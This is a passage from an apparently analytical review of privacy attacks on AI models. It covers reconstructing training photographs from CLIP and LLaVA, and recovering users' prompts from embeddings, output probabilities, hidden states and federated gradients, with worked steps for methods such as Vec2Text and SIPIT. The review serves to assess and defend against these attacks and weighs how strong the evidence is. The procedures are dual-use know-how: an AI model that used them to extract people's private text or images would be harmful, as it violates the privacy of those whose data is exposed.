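The paper's headline success rate, as judged by people, is 61.21 per cent. This result, for LLaVA on CelebA, was the highest of six tests, and the other five gave between 53 and 57 per cent. Online workers saw each reconstruction with real photographs of the target and answered yes or no, so random answers would give about 50 per cent. When Gemini judged the same six tests, the rates varied much more, from 32 to 78 per cent. One explanation for the difference is that many workers guessed. The paper also reports 4,240 participants for FaceScrub, which is exactly eight reconstructions for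 each of 530 people, so this may be a count of judgements rather than people.

### How far the results reach

The CelebA experiment gives the best evidence of a leak. The researchers invented the names and assigned them at random, so the link between name and face must have come from fine-tuning. The experiment also largely avoids the typical-face problem, because an invented name could hint at a person's gender but not at a particular face. Gemini accepted 67 per cent of the reconstructions, whereas in the trial by Ho and colleagues it accepted only 4.4 per cent of real photographs of the wrong person. The fine-tuned model must therefore have stored a good deal about which face went with which name.

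FaceScrub is weaker evidence because it contains actors under their real names. *Does CLIP Know My Face?* (2022) used the same 530 actors to test what CLIP models had learned from web data. Some of what LLaVA has learned about their faces may therefore come from pre-training. The problem is worse for the dog images, since a general-purpose model has probably seen most breeds before. An image of a typical Labrador also reveals nothing private about anyone. Running the attack on each model before fine-tuning would show how much it had already learned.

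The fine-tuning data were also much more uniform than web data, with about 200 photographs per person in FaceScrub. Rewording the question during the attack made little difference, with success rates between 59 and 61 per cent. But a single captioned race picture would create a much weaker link between Hanne's name and her face.

The attacker must also already know the name. Someone who knows Hanne's name can look her up on the club's website, which is easier than inverting a model. The attack would reveal something new if the only photographs of her were private, for example if her clinic had fine-tuned a model on named pictures of its patients and published the parameters.

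A stranger who photographs Hanne in the street has her face but not her name. *Multi modal Identity Extraction* (2025) tries to recover a person's name from CLIP using only pictures of their face. Earlier tests of whether CLIP could recognize a face required the tester to supply the true name. For someone like Hanne, going from face to name is probably more worrying than the reverse, because photographs of strangers are easy to take.

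Nguyen and colleagues also attacked LLaVA-1.6 and MiniGPT-v2 as their developers released them. They asked for the name of the person in the image, set the answer to a celebrity's name, such as Beyoncé, and searched for a matching face. The paper shows pairs of real photographs and reconstructions that look alike, but gives no success rate. The pairs suggest that the public models store information about what some very famous people look like. They can't show which part of the model stores this information, or whether the attack would work for someone with a single photograph online.

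### LeakyCLIP

CLIP gives an attacker a more direct target because it places images and text in a shared embedding space. Kazemi and colleagues had already adjusted images until their embeddings matched a written prompt. *LeakyCLIP* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tries to recover particular training images this way. The attacker has CLIP's parameters and the exact caption paired with the image in the training data.

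The attack, also called LeakyCLIP, makes three changes to the earlier method:

1. It makes the search smoother. CLIP's image encoder can react strongly to pixel changes that no person would notice, which makes its gradients noisy. The attacker takes a copy of the encoder and looks for small changes to ordinary photographs that shift their embeddings as much as possible. The attacker then trains the copy to return the original embeddings anyway.
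2. It aims at a better target. The embedding of a caption says little about layout or scale. The attacker therefore uses 2,000 other image-text pairs to learn a matrix that converts text embeddings into approximate image embeddings.
3. It cleans up the result. The attacker adds noise to the reconstruction and lets Stable Diffusion remove it, which sharpens edges and textures.

For the second change, let the rows of $U_T$ and $U_I$ be the text and image embeddings of the 2,000 pairs. The attacker picks the matrix $M$ that makes the predictions as close as possible to the true image embeddings:

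$$M=\arg\min_{M}\lVert U_I-U_T M\rVert^2$$

Multiplying the embedding of Hanne's caption by $M$ gives an estimate of her photograph's embedding. The attacker then starts with an image of random noise and adjusts its pixels, penalizing speckle, until its embedding points in nearly the same direction as the estimate. For images outside the 2,000 pairs, the estimates had an average cosine similarity of 0.8 to the true embeddings, where 1 means the same direction.

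The matrix can only use information in the caption and general patterns from the other pairs, so it can't supply the colour of Hanne's shirt if the colour isn't in the caption. Any such detail has to come from what CLIP's encoder learned about the picture, or from the image generator in the last step.

Chen and colleagues call a reconstruction "highly similar" if it passes thresholds on four measures of resemblance at once. By this strict standard, the attack recovered at most 4.2 per cent of 5,000 images from LAION-2B, while the earlier method recovered none. The average reconstruction was still poor. The 258 per cent improvement the paper highlights is a rise from 0.042 to 0.151 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical.

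The best rate on 5,000 pictures of faces was 5.68 per cent. The pictures came from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a research set of photographs of named people, and from LAION's pictures of famous people.

The rates were lowest for the largest of the three CLIP encoders, at 0.8 per cent on LAION and 1.02 per cent on faces. Chen and colleagues attribute the low rates to a harder search, so the result isn't evidence that larger encoders memorise less.

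### CLIP's memory and the generator's

Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on LAION images too, so a likeness in the final picture might come from it instead of CLIP.

As precautions, Chen and colleagues gave the generator only the noisy reconstruction, not the caption, and stopped the clean-up as soon as the picture drifted too far from its starting point. They also had Stable Diffusion generate an image from the true caption, without CLIP's reconstruction, as a control. The table shows the share of highly similar images.

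| How the image was made | LAION-2B | Furniture pictures | Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller encoder (ViT-B-16), before the clean-up | 1.0% | 0.68% | 0.2% |
| Smaller encoder, after the clean-up | 4.2% | 3.84% | 1.4% |
| Largest encoder (ViT-L-14), before the clean-up | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Largest encoder, after the clean-up | 0.8% | 0.42% | 0.2% |
| Stable Diffusion with the caption alone | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

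For the smaller encoder, the full attack clearly beat the control, and some images passed even before the clean-up, which is reasonable evidence that not everything came from Stable Diffusion. For the largest encoder, 0.8 per cent of LAION images passed with the full attack and 0.4 per cent with the control, or about 40 images against 20. On the furniture pictures, Stable Diffusion alone had a slightly higher average structural similarity (0.130) than the attack on the largest encoder (0.121).

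Most of the successes also appeared only after the clean-up. Applying it to the earlier method's images, without the other two changes, raised the smaller encoder's success rate on LAION from zero to 0.8 per cent. Chen and colleagues say that the clean-up mainly adds texture and leaves the overall picture alone, and a sharper picture would pass a strict test more often. But a generator that has memorised a photograph might also fill in the missing details when given a blurred version. The control doesn't test this possibility, because it gives Stable Diffusion a caption instead of a blurred picture.

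A stronger control would compare CLIP models trained with and without the photograph, as in the déjà vu experiments. The main results don't include this comparison, because over 98 per cent of the test images were in the training data. For faces, the paper doesn't report even the Stable Diffusion control, although a generator is especially likely to have learned what famous people look like.

Chen and colleagues also tested reconstructions too poor to resemble the original, using images from before the clean-up. They trained a classifier to decide from the similarity scores whether a photograph had been in CLIP's training data. The classifier was right for 83 to 91 per cent of 140 test photographs. This is membership inference, because the tester needs the real photograph to compute the scores.

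Gomez points out in *Rethinking Membership Inference Attacks for CLIP* that most near-perfect results against CLIP have a flaw like WikiMIA's, because the members and non-members come from different datasets. Chen and colleagues avoided the crudest form of this mistake by drawing both groups from the same set of faces and matching them by person. However, they counted a photograph as a member if they found a near copy in LAION-400M, and photographs that many websites copy may differ from the rest in ways unrelated to CLIP's training. Repeating the test on a CLIP model trained on other data would show whether they differ in this way.

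### What an exact caption is worth

Small changes to the caption weaken the attack. A single spelling mistake reduced structural similarity 13.8 times as much for the highly similar images as for the others. Chen and colleagues suggest that CLIP ties some images to the exact characters of their captions. A simpler explanation for at least part of this effect is that an image with a starting similarity of 0.7 can lose much more than one that starts at 0.1.

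Either way, a stranger who knows only Hanne's name would probably recover little. As with long text prompts, anyone who has the exact caption has probably seen the page it came from.

The exception is a photograph that is no longer available. If the running club deleted Hanne's picture at her request, an attacker could still find the caption in an old copy of the dataset and use LeakyCLIP to try to recover the picture. The success rate would be a few per cent at best, and the attacker would have no original to check the result against.

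Chen and colleagues argue from theory that longer captions make images easier to recover. Their argument assumes that CLIP's encoder never gives two different images the same embedding. This can't be exactly true, because any continuous function that maps about 150,000 pixel values to fewer than a thousand numbers must give some images the same embedding. They present the theory as intuition rather than a description of CLIP. More detail plausibly helps, since each added word rules out some pictures, but a picture that fits a detailed description is not necessarily the one from the training data.

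### A faster generator

The distilled-diffusion attack that Zhou and colleagues call DDMI also targets CLIP's shared space. According to their survey, it aims to recover private training images and requires white-box access to CLIP. Peng and colleagues proposed the attack in a paper they submitted to ICLR 2025 and then withdrew.

LeakyCLIP searches over pixels and uses a diffusion model only at the end, while DDMI uses one as the generative prior throughout. This takes a lot of computation with an ordinary diffusion model, which produces an image through many rounds of noise removal. With 50 rounds per image, a search of 200 updates would need 10,000 passes through the generator, and the attacker would have to compute gradients through them.

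Distillation trains a second generator to produce in one step what the first produces in many, so the same search needs only 200 passes. The attack takes less computation, but what CLIP has stored doesn't change.

A distilled generator could also retain what the original memorized of the target photograph. Zhou and colleagues' account of DDMI includes no success rate and no control for this possibility, so it is better evidence about how much computation the attack needs than about memorization.

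### Small classifiers on frozen embeddings

Many organisations use a foundation model without changing it. They run their own images through it, keep the embeddings, and train a small classifier on those, so only the classifier learns from the images. Hanne's clinic might do this with 100 photographs of skin, to distinguish rashes caused by epilepsy drugs from other rashes.

Oz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning*, showed that the parameters of a classifier built on a frozen model can reveal the images used to train the classifier. They used four frozen models, including CLIP and DINO, which learns from images without labels. For their main tests, they trained classifiers on 100 photographs to tell animals from plants or one group of dishes from another. Most of these classifiers were over 95 per cent accurate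 on new images.

The attack relies on a result about how training ends. For certain networks with two classes, long training brings the parameters close to a weighted sum of gradients, with one term for each training example:

$$\theta\approx\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\,y_i\,\nabla_\theta\phi(x_i;\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the classifier's parameters, $\phi$ is its output, $x_i$ is the embedding of training image $i$, and $y_i$ is that image's class, written as 1 or −1. The weight $\lambda_i$ is positive only for examples close to the boundary between the classes. The attacker knows $\theta$ and searches for embeddings and weights that make the two sides match.

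This works partly because the classifier is large compared with its data. A hundred embeddings of 768 numbers each give 76,800 unknowns, while the connections into the classifier's hidden layer alone give 384,000 known parameters. A classifier with no hidden layer would have only about 768 parameters. These would be a weighted sum of the embeddings, and many different sets of images could produce the same sum. Oz and colleagues found that their method does poorly on such models and suggest that having so few parameters may be the reason.

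The attacker next has to turn each recovered embedding into a picture. For DINO and two similar models, Oz and colleagues adjusted an image until its embedding pointed in the same direction as the recovered one. They produced the image with an untrained network, which tends to generate natural-looking images. Because this network was not trained on any photographs, the results can't contain training images memorised by another generator, which is a clear advantage over LeakyCLIP.

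This method didn't work well on CLIP, although CLIP seems to retain more information about its input than a comparable classifier does. Oz and colleagues instead used a pre-trained diffusion generator. It produced attractive pictures of the right kind of thing even when the match was poor, so its pictures are weaker evidence about a particular training image.

### Choosing among 25,000 candidates

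For each classifier, the search produced between 25,000 and 50,000 candidate embeddings, most of them useless. Turning one into a picture took about 30 minutes on a single graphics processor, so 25,000 would take about 17 months.

In their main experiments, Oz and colleagues selected candidates by comparing them with the true training embeddings, then converted the 40 best matches. This proves that the classifier's parameters contain the information. It doesn't show that an attacker could find it, because the comparison requires the true embeddings, and an attacker who already had those would have little reason to search for them.

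Their alternative uses only the candidates. Different runs of the search tend to find the same good candidates, so these form clusters. The researchers grouped 25,000 candidates into 1,000 clusters, averaged the embeddings in each of the 45 largest, and converted the averages into pictures. Many resembled training images. The method removes the main unrealistic assumption, but they demonstrated it on only one DINO-based classifier trained on photographs of food. They used a different model, with much smaller images, to test how the number of clusters affects the results.

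The attack also needs the classifier's parameters, a small training set, and weight decay, a common training setting that keeps parameters from growing too large. Stopping training early would not necessarily help prevent the attack. In one test, the number of recoverable images levelled off after about 2,000 training steps, while accuracy on new images kept improving until 10,000.

If the clinic keeps the foundation model frozen, its patients' photographs won't be stored in that model, but publishing the small classifier could still expose them. Patients whose rashes are hard to classify would be most at risk, because the method best recovers examples near the classifier's decision boundary. However, nobody in these experiments was identifiable, and an attacker would need other information to connect a recovered picture of a rash to Hanne.

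### Access and evidence still missing

The image-reconstruction attacks on CLIP and generative vision-language models that Zhou and colleagues describe all require white-box access, so the attacker must be an insider or target a model whose developers have published its parameters. These attacks don't show that a customer of a closed chatbot could reconstruct its training photographs.

Attacks on ordinary classifiers suggest how someone might invert an image-text model without full access to it. MIRROR, one method in the survey, uses a genetic algorithm instead of gradients. It repeatedly selects the images with the highest confidence scores, then combines and varies them. Another method, LOKT, needs only the target's top label for each image. It queries the target with synthetic images, trains a stand-in model on the answers, and then attacks the stand-in, to which it has full access.

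Both would be harder to use on a chatbot. If the service returned only text, the attacker would see only whether it gave the name "Hanne Torvik", and nearly every random face would get another answer or a refusal. Token probabilities would help, because the attacker could see whether a change to the face made her name slightly more likely. A stand-in for a model trained on the web would also have to copy what the target learned about Hanne specifically, which a few general queries are unlikely to reveal.

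Other kinds of model need different evidence. SAM outlines objects and doesn't produce names or captions, so an attacker could not start with Hanne's name the way attacks on CLIP do. The survey by Zhou and colleagues covers images, text and graphs, so it doesn't show what is possible with audio or video. UMID worked on voices, but it only tests membership.

These experiments also don't establish that an attacker can recover a private person's photograph that appeared only once in the training data, which is Hanne's case. Nguyen and colleagues reconstructed celebrities, mostly from models fine-tuned on many pictures of each, and Oz and colleagues reconstructed food, plants and animals. LeakyCLIP comes closest to Hanne's case because it recovered some ordinary web images, but Chen and colleagues don't report how many copies of each were in the training data.

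## Recovering users' inputs from embeddings, hidden states and gradients

Attacks on training data work poorly on a photograph that appeared only once. Attacks that recover a user's input avoid this problem because they use numbers that the software computes directly from that input, such as Hanne Torvik's question to the medical search service about her seizures.

The numbers might be a text embedding in a database, next-token probabilities, hidden states that pass between machines, or the gradients and activations that participants exchange while training a model together.

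### Text embeddings

The search service keeps its embeddings in a vector database, which finds the stored embeddings closest to a new one. Another company often hosts the database and receives only the embeddings, not the text, which appears to protect privacy.

According to *ALGEN* (2025), an attack from 2020 could recover over half of the words in a text from its embedding, but not their order. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) recovered whole passages with a method called Vec2Text:

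1. Embed millions of public texts with the model that produced the stolen embedding, and train a network to guess a text from its embedding.
2. Embed the guess and compare the result with the stolen embedding.
3. Give a second network the guess, both embeddings and the difference between them, and let it write a corrected text.
4. Repeat the comparison and correction until the embeddings stop getting closer.

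The attacker is looking for the text $x$ whose embedding $\phi(x)$ points in the same direction as the stolen embedding $e$:

$$\hat{x}=\arg\max_x\ \cos(\phi(x),e)$$

If the embedding of an attacker's guess has a cosine similarity of exactly 1 with the target embedding, the guess is almost certainly the original text, because two different texts hardly ever share an embedding. Attackers who extract training data cannot check their results this way.

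| Embedding model | Text | Corrections | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base (open) | Wikipedia, 32 tokens | None | 0% |
| GTR-base | Wikipedia, 32 tokens | 50 rounds | 40.6% |
| GTR-base | Wikipedia, 32 tokens | 50 rounds, several candidates in each | 92.0% |
| OpenAI's ada-002 | Web text, about 32 tokens | 50 rounds, several candidates in each | 60.9% |
| OpenAI's ada-002 | Web text, about 81 tokens | 50 rounds, several candidates in each | 8.0% |

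Longer texts are harder to reconstruct because an embedding has the same number of values however long the text is. Reconstructions of 81-token texts still contained most of the original words. Hanne's question is a single short sentence, and the attack works best on texts of that length.

Morris and colleagues also attacked embeddings of hospital notes truncated to 32 tokens, with invented names in place of those the hospital had removed. Vec2Text recovered 26 per cent of the notes exactly and 89 per cent of the full names, whereas its first guess alone recovered only 11 per cent of the names. Some errors, such as "Arpson" for "Arntson", were too small to protect the name. The attack also required little money or computing power. Embedding five million training texts cost about $35 at 2023 prices, and training the slowest model took two days on four graphics processors.

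Newer commercial embedding models have the same weakness. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) retrained Vec2Text on embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed. Training took about 61 hours for each model on five processors. They tested the attack on texts of 60 to 80 characters and ignored capitalisation. With OpenAI's model, it recovered 47.4 per cent of health-related instructions, 24.5 per cent of general ones, 14.4 per cent of Wikipedia passages and 9.8 per cent of code snippets. With Mistral's, it recovered 31.6 per cent of the health-related instructions.

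The health figure may overstate the risk to Hanne, because many of those instructions begin with stock phrases like "What are the symptoms of", which are not private. Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often the attack got the disease or the drug right. On the other hand, they allowed at most five corrections and kept only one candidate in each round. Keeping several candidates at least doubled the share of exact matches in the 2023 experiments, so an attacker willing to run a longer search would probably do better.

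Vec2Text needs millions of texts paired with their embeddings. *ALGEN* reduces this to a small leaked sample, typically one to eight thousand pairs. It trains a text generator on embeddings from the attacker's own model and uses the leaked pairs to map the stolen embeddings into that model's embedding space.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero2Text*, do without leaked pairs or a trained decoder. A language model proposes possible next words for the reconstruction, and the attacker's own embedding model embeds each candidate. The attack sends only the most promising candidates to the target's embedding model, then uses the answers to update a matrix $W$ that converts the attacker's embeddings into the target's:

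$$W=(E^{\top}E+\lambda I)^{-1}E^{\top}\tilde{E}$$

The rows of $E$ are the attacker's embeddings of the candidates sent so far, the rows of $\tilde{E}$ are the target's embeddings of the same texts, and $\lambda$ keeps $W$ from fitting a few examples too closely. The attack uses the updated $W$ to estimate how well the remaining candidates match the stolen embedding, keeps the best matches, and moves on to the next word.

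Zero2Text scored 25.6 out of 100 against text-embedding-3-small on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording, compared with 13.7 for ALGEN and 8.3 for Vec2Text. But Kim and colleagues gave Vec2Text only 1,000 training texts instead of millions. Elaasar and Lopes tested a fully trained version against the same OpenAI model, and it scored between 54 and 86 on prose, though on different texts. Zero2Text can roughly reconstruct text without preparation, and it did equally well on medical abstracts, but an attacker who can spend a few days on training can still recover much more text with Vec2Text.

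*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) compares the published reconstruction attacks and notes that all of them need either access to the embedding model or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. This requirement does little to protect a service that uses a commercial embedding model, because anybody can buy access to the same model. A service could add noise to its embeddings, but *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes an attack that first trains a network to remove the noise.

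### Next-token probabilities

Each next-token probability a language model computes depends on the whole prompt. Suppose a clinic's chatbot adds a patient's letter to the prompt without showing it to the user. If the letter mentions epilepsy, "seizure" becomes slightly more probable as the next token, even if the answer never uses the word. One such change could have many causes, but the probabilities of all the tokens in a 128,000-token vocabulary together provide many more clues to what the letter says.

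The clues are not independent of each other. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model computes all of these probabilities from a last hidden state $h$ with only 4,096 values. Each token $i$ has its own list of weights $w_i$, and

$$\log p_i=w_i\cdot h-\log\sum_j e^{w_j\cdot h}$$

The last term is the same for every token. It disappears if one subtracts the log-probability of a reference token, here token 0:

$$\log p_i-\log p_0=(w_i-w_0)\cdot h$$

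Each difference is a weighted sum of the values in $h$. With 4,096 suitably chosen differences, one can solve for $h$ and compute every other probability from it.

A toy model with four tokens and a hidden state of two values shows why a model's output probabilities can be compressed without loss. Suppose the tokens have the weights (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). If the second token is twice as probable as the first, and the third is three times as probable as the first, then the fourth must be six times as probable as the first, so its probability doesn't need to be stored. In the same way, a vector of 128,000 probabilities can be compressed to about a thirtieth of its length without losing information.

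An earlier attack trained a network to turn a single probability vector into the prompt. PILS (Nazir and colleagues, 2025) uses the compression to give such a network the vectors for several consecutive generated tokens. The extra vectors can help because a detail of the prompt that hardly affects the first word of an answer may affect the fifth. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) report in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that PILS recovers more prompts exactly than the earlier method, though it doesn't guarantee recovery.

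These attacks need precise probabilities for thousands of tokens. A service that returns only text reveals much less, although other attacks have reconstructed approximate prompts from text alone. The person who receives the probabilities usually wrote the prompt, so they have nothing to recover. The danger is limited to prompts to which a service adds text the user isn't supposed to see, such as its own instructions or a document about somebody else.

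### Hidden states and the injectivity result

A model that is too large for one computer can run on several, with each machine computing some of the layers and passing the hidden states to the next. In Petals, for example, each participant hosts a few layers. A phone can also run the first layers and leave the rest to a cloud server. In both cases, the later machines receive hidden states instead of the prompt.

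Some operations inside a language model can turn different inputs into the same output, so people often assume that hidden states lose part of the text. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts practically never end in the same hidden state. Mathematicians call a function with this property injective. Write $r(s;\theta)$ for the hidden state at the last token of prompt $s$ in a model with parameters $\theta$. Then, with probability one,

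$$s\neq s'\implies r(s;\theta)\neq r(s';\theta)$$

The proof covers the standard design of text-generating models and goes roughly like this:

1. Take two different prompts and treat the distance between their last hidden states as a function of the model's parameters. This function is so smooth that it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a vanishingly thin set of parameters.
2. It is not zero everywhere, because one can construct parameters that separate the two prompts.
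3. Developers start training from random parameters, which have no chance of falling exactly in the thin set. Gradient descent does not move them into it.
4. The number of possible prompts up to a given length is finite, so the result holds for all pairs together.

The researchers also compared the last hidden states of 100,000 prompts, or about five billion pairs, in several models and found no two that were the same. In the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart, while the threshold for calling two states identical was a millionth. Prompts can all have different hidden states because they come from a finite list, whereas CLIP must give some images the same embedding because pixel values vary continuously.

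The same paper introduces SIPIT, an algorithm that turns hidden states back into text. The hidden state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. SIPIT therefore tries first tokens until one reproduces the first hidden state, keeps that token, and does the same for the next position. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a 20-token prompt takes at most a million attempts, compared with $50{,}000^{20}$ for a search through whole prompts. SIPIT uses gradients to try likely tokens first. It recovered all 100 test prompts from GPT-2 Small exactly, in 28 seconds on average. For ten-token prompts in a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, it took about nine minutes and made no mistakes.

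A hidden state can still be hard to invert even if the mapping from prompts to hidden states is injective. Encryption is injective too, since otherwise nobody could decrypt the message, but it is hard to invert without the key. SIPIT needs the model's parameters and the hidden states at every position. An attacker might get the hidden states from a server that processes the later layers, or from a leaked cache of the intermediate values that a chatbot stores to avoid recomputing them. Nikolaou and colleagues leave open how to recover a prompt efficiently from the last hidden state alone.

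The theorem also assumes exact numbers, but computers round them. A hidden state with 4,096 values of 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits. Specifying an arbitrary token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so one such state cannot distinguish all possible prompts of more than about 3,900 tokens. Hanne's question is far shorter than that, but a long medical history could exceed the limit.

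The theorem doesn't help someone who sees only a chatbot's answer, because two prompts with different hidden states can still produce the same words. Nor does it imply that anyone can recover training data from the parameters. Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a model contains no personal data, but Nikolaou and colleagues point out that this argument concerned parameters, not the hidden states computed from a user's prompt. They conclude that a company that stores or transmits hidden states is handling the user's text and should have the same legal duties as for the text itself. Their conclusion is convincing for a full set of hidden states from a published model, but less obvious for a single state from a model that nobody else can run.

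Recovering an input also depends on which inputs the attacker considers. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) describes language models as invertible only for a restricted set of inputs. If the attacker can try any numbers as input, one that produces nearly the right output may not resemble the original. This is a serious problem for images, which have no vocabulary to limit the possible inputs.

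### Images in a split model

In a generative vision-language model, the projected image patches pass through the same layers as the text. *Image Prompt Reconstruction Attacks on Distributed MLLM Inference Frameworks* (Luo, Chang and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of the image can still be recovered after this processing. An "MLLM" is a language model that also takes images.

In the tested models, the image comes before the question and each position generally draws only on earlier ones, so the question has little or no effect on the image's hidden states. Replacing "Describe this image" with a detailed description left reconstruction errors unchanged in Phi 4 Multimodal and changed them only slightly in Gemma 3, whose normalisation layers mix in some information from the whole prompt.

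The hidden states also preserve much of the picture's layout. When the researchers covered one patch of an image, the hidden state at the corresponding position changed most, although the effect spread to other positions in deeper layers. The tokens that mark the start and end of an image have nearly constant hidden states, so an attacker can use them to find the image within a longer prompt. This worked perfectly in three of the four model families and found over 90 per cent of the image's hidden states in the fourth.

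Their attacker is an ordinary participant in a network like Petals who hosts some of the layers and can submit their own images. By collecting the hidden states of those images, the attacker can train a neural network to convert each state back into a patch and join the patches. This recovers colours and outlines from early layers but does worse on deeper ones. The researchers also trained a diffusion generator to produce an image from the hidden states. Its images are plausible at any depth, but they often show the right kind of object in the wrong arrangement, so an attacker could easily mistake an invented detail for a real one.

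Images can be reconstructed more accurately when a model divides them more finely. Luo and colleagues enlarged small pictures before giving them to Qwen 2.5 VL, which added no information but increased the number of image embeddings from 4 to 324. For photographs of faces, the average pixel error of reconstructions from a middle layer fell from 0.120 to 0.070. A developer who improves a model's perception of detail in this way also makes its users' images easier to reconstruct.

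*Inverting the Hidden* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recovers both the image and the text. It assumes a more powerful attacker, a cloud server that also has the parameters of the layers on the user's device, which is realistic if the model is public. The attack trains one network to reverse the image's path through the model and another to predict the token at each position. It then runs the reconstructed image and text forward through the device's layers and adjusts them so that the resulting hidden states match the user's more closely.

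The table shows results for Qwen3-VL, which has 36 layers numbered from 0. Image quality is in decibels, and 20 decibels means a typical error of about a tenth of the brightness range.

| Layer after which the model is split | Image quality (faces) | Tokens recovered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.7 | 100.0% |
| 11 | 20.5 | 99.2% |
| 23 | 19.2 | 97.9% |
| 35 | 17.7 | 91.4% |

When Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-1.5 were split about two thirds of the way through, the attack recovered 95.7 per cent of texts exactly. It took under 0.3 seconds per token, while SIPIT took between one and three minutes. SIPIT also made mistakes on these models, and for one set of questions about images it recovered only 38 per cent of texts exactly. This may be because each text state also depends on the image, which the attacker does not know exactly.

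The evidence about faces is a little weaker than it looks. A classifier for ten traits, such as glasses or a moustache, was right about 84 to 90 per cent of the time on the reconstructions and 94 per cent on the originals. But some of these traits are rare, so answering "no moustache" every time would be right for nearly everyone. Jin and colleagues also predicted the traits directly from the hidden states, giving equal weight to people with and without each trait, and were right 77 to 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the hidden states clearly contain information about a person's appearance.

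They also derived a condition for when such a trait remains recoverable. Let $J_c$ describe how the hidden state responds to meaningful changes in an image, such as a smile, and $J_u$ how it responds to incidental ones, such as brightness. The condition is

$$\gamma=\sigma_{\min}\big((I-J_uJ_u^{\dagger})J_c\big)>0$$

The inner bracket removes every part of the response that an incidental change could also produce, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the size of the weakest response that remains. $\sigma_{\min}$ was positive in all 2,800 measurements. These covered only a selected set of traits and incidental changes, so they are evidence that general features can be recovered, but not that every detail can.

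Fine detail seems hard to recover. On Qwen3-VL, the final adjustment brought the hidden states 61 per cent closer to the originals but hardly sharpened the edges in the picture, probably because many slightly different images have almost the same hidden states. Luo and colleagues' reconstructions were only 64 by 64 pixels. If Hanne photographed her prescription, these attacks might show a sheet of paper without making it legible. However, the cloud server in Jin and colleagues' study also computes the model's answer, so if she asked what dose the prescription gives, the server would have the dose without reconstructing anything.

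Jin and colleagues describe CapRecover, an earlier attack published by Xiu and Zhang in 2025, as recovering visual attributes rather than the complete input. For text alone, Luo and colleagues cite an earlier attack that recovered over 95 per cent of the input in a distributed model, with no more access than their own attacker has.

### Gradients and activations in joint training

Suppose Hanne's clinic and several hospitals want to train a model together without exchanging patients' photographs. They can use federated learning, in which each sends gradients to a central server that combines them and updates the shared model.

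A gradient can contain its input almost directly. Take a layer that multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$. For a single training example, the gradient of the error $\ell$ is

$$\nabla_W\ell=\delta\,x^{\top}$$

where $\delta$ measures how the error depends on the layer's output. Every row of this gradient that is not zero is a multiple of $x$, so the server can read off the input up to its scale. In a deeper layer, $x$ is a hidden state and not the photograph itself. With several examples, the gradient is an average in which the inputs mix.

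A general attack therefore searches for a batch of images $x_1,\ldots,x_B$, with labels $y_1,\ldots,y_B$, that would produce a gradient close to the observed one, $g$:

$$\min_{x_1,\ldots,x_B}\ d\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_j,y_j),\ g\right)$$

Here $d$ measures the mismatch between the two gradients. Attacks on text can use the vocabulary to rule out most candidates, while attacks on images often rely on a generator.

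In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026) tested on image classifiers whether participants have more privacy when they train only low-rank adapters and so send far fewer numbers. With ordinary adapters, the reconstructed images often had patches in the wrong places, because a jumbled image can produce nearly the same gradient as the original. The researchers then let the server specify extra trainable parameters for the position of each patch in every layer. The gradients of these parameters help the attacker put the patches back in order.

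| What the server receives | Similarity without the extra parameters | Similarity with them |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient from one small picture | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| Gradient from one face | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| Gradient from a batch of four small pictures | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| Combined update after several steps on 16 small pictures | 0.07–0.08 | 0.22–0.24 |

A similarity of 1 means identical images. The attack works well when a participant sends a gradient computed from a single image, but much less well in the setting in the last row, which is closer to how hospitals would train. It also assumes that the server has the labels and a generator trained on similar images.

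The researchers describe the server as curious but honest, which is generous because it chooses a model design that makes the attack easier. The clinic might have no reason to object to that design, however, because Badiya and colleagues report that the extra parameters improve the model. Some earlier attacks on adapters required the server to tamper with the model's weights, which participants are more likely to detect.

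Organisations can also divide the model between them during training. The clinic runs the first layers and sends their output, called activations, to a server that runs the rest and returns gradients. Activation inversion recovers the clinic's data from these activations. Activations are hidden states, so the attack works much as it does on a finished model in use. However, the clinic's layers change during training, and the same patient's record may pass through them several times, which gives the server several chances to recover it.

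Jin and colleagues cite attacks that reconstruct complete text from this kind of split training. Luo and colleagues describe attacks on images that targeted small classifiers, whose layers are far simpler than a foundation model's. When they adapted two of these attacks to large vision-language models, both produced plausible results only for faces.

### Who can carry out these attacks

| What the attacker sees | Who is in a position to see it | What else the attacker needs | Where this happens |
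|---|---|---|---|
| Text embeddings | The database's host, or anyone who copies the database | Queries to the embedding model, or leaked pairs | Document search, and chatbots that look things up |
| Next-token probabilities | A customer of a service that returns them | Hidden text in the prompt that is worth recovering | Services built on a language model |
| Hidden states | Another participant, or the cloud server | The first layers' parameters, or the ability to submit prompts | Models divided between machines |
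| Gradients or activations | The server that coordinates training | Usually small batches and knowledge of the model | Joint training by several organisations |

Embeddings are the most realistic target. Many companies store them, often with an outside host, and an intruder who copies the database once can keep the copy until better recovery methods appear. If the search service deletes Hanne's question but keeps its embedding, an attacker may still be able to recover much of the question. The attacker could connect it to her only if the question included her name or the database stored an account number beside the embedding.

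Hidden states allow the most accurate recovery of text, but they expose fewer people. When Hanne uses an ordinary chatbot, the provider receives her words directly and doesn't need to reconstruct them. She is at risk if she uses a model divided across computers in the belief that this keeps her prompt private. A network like Petals adds to the risk because a stranger can access other people's hidden states just by joining and hosting some layers.

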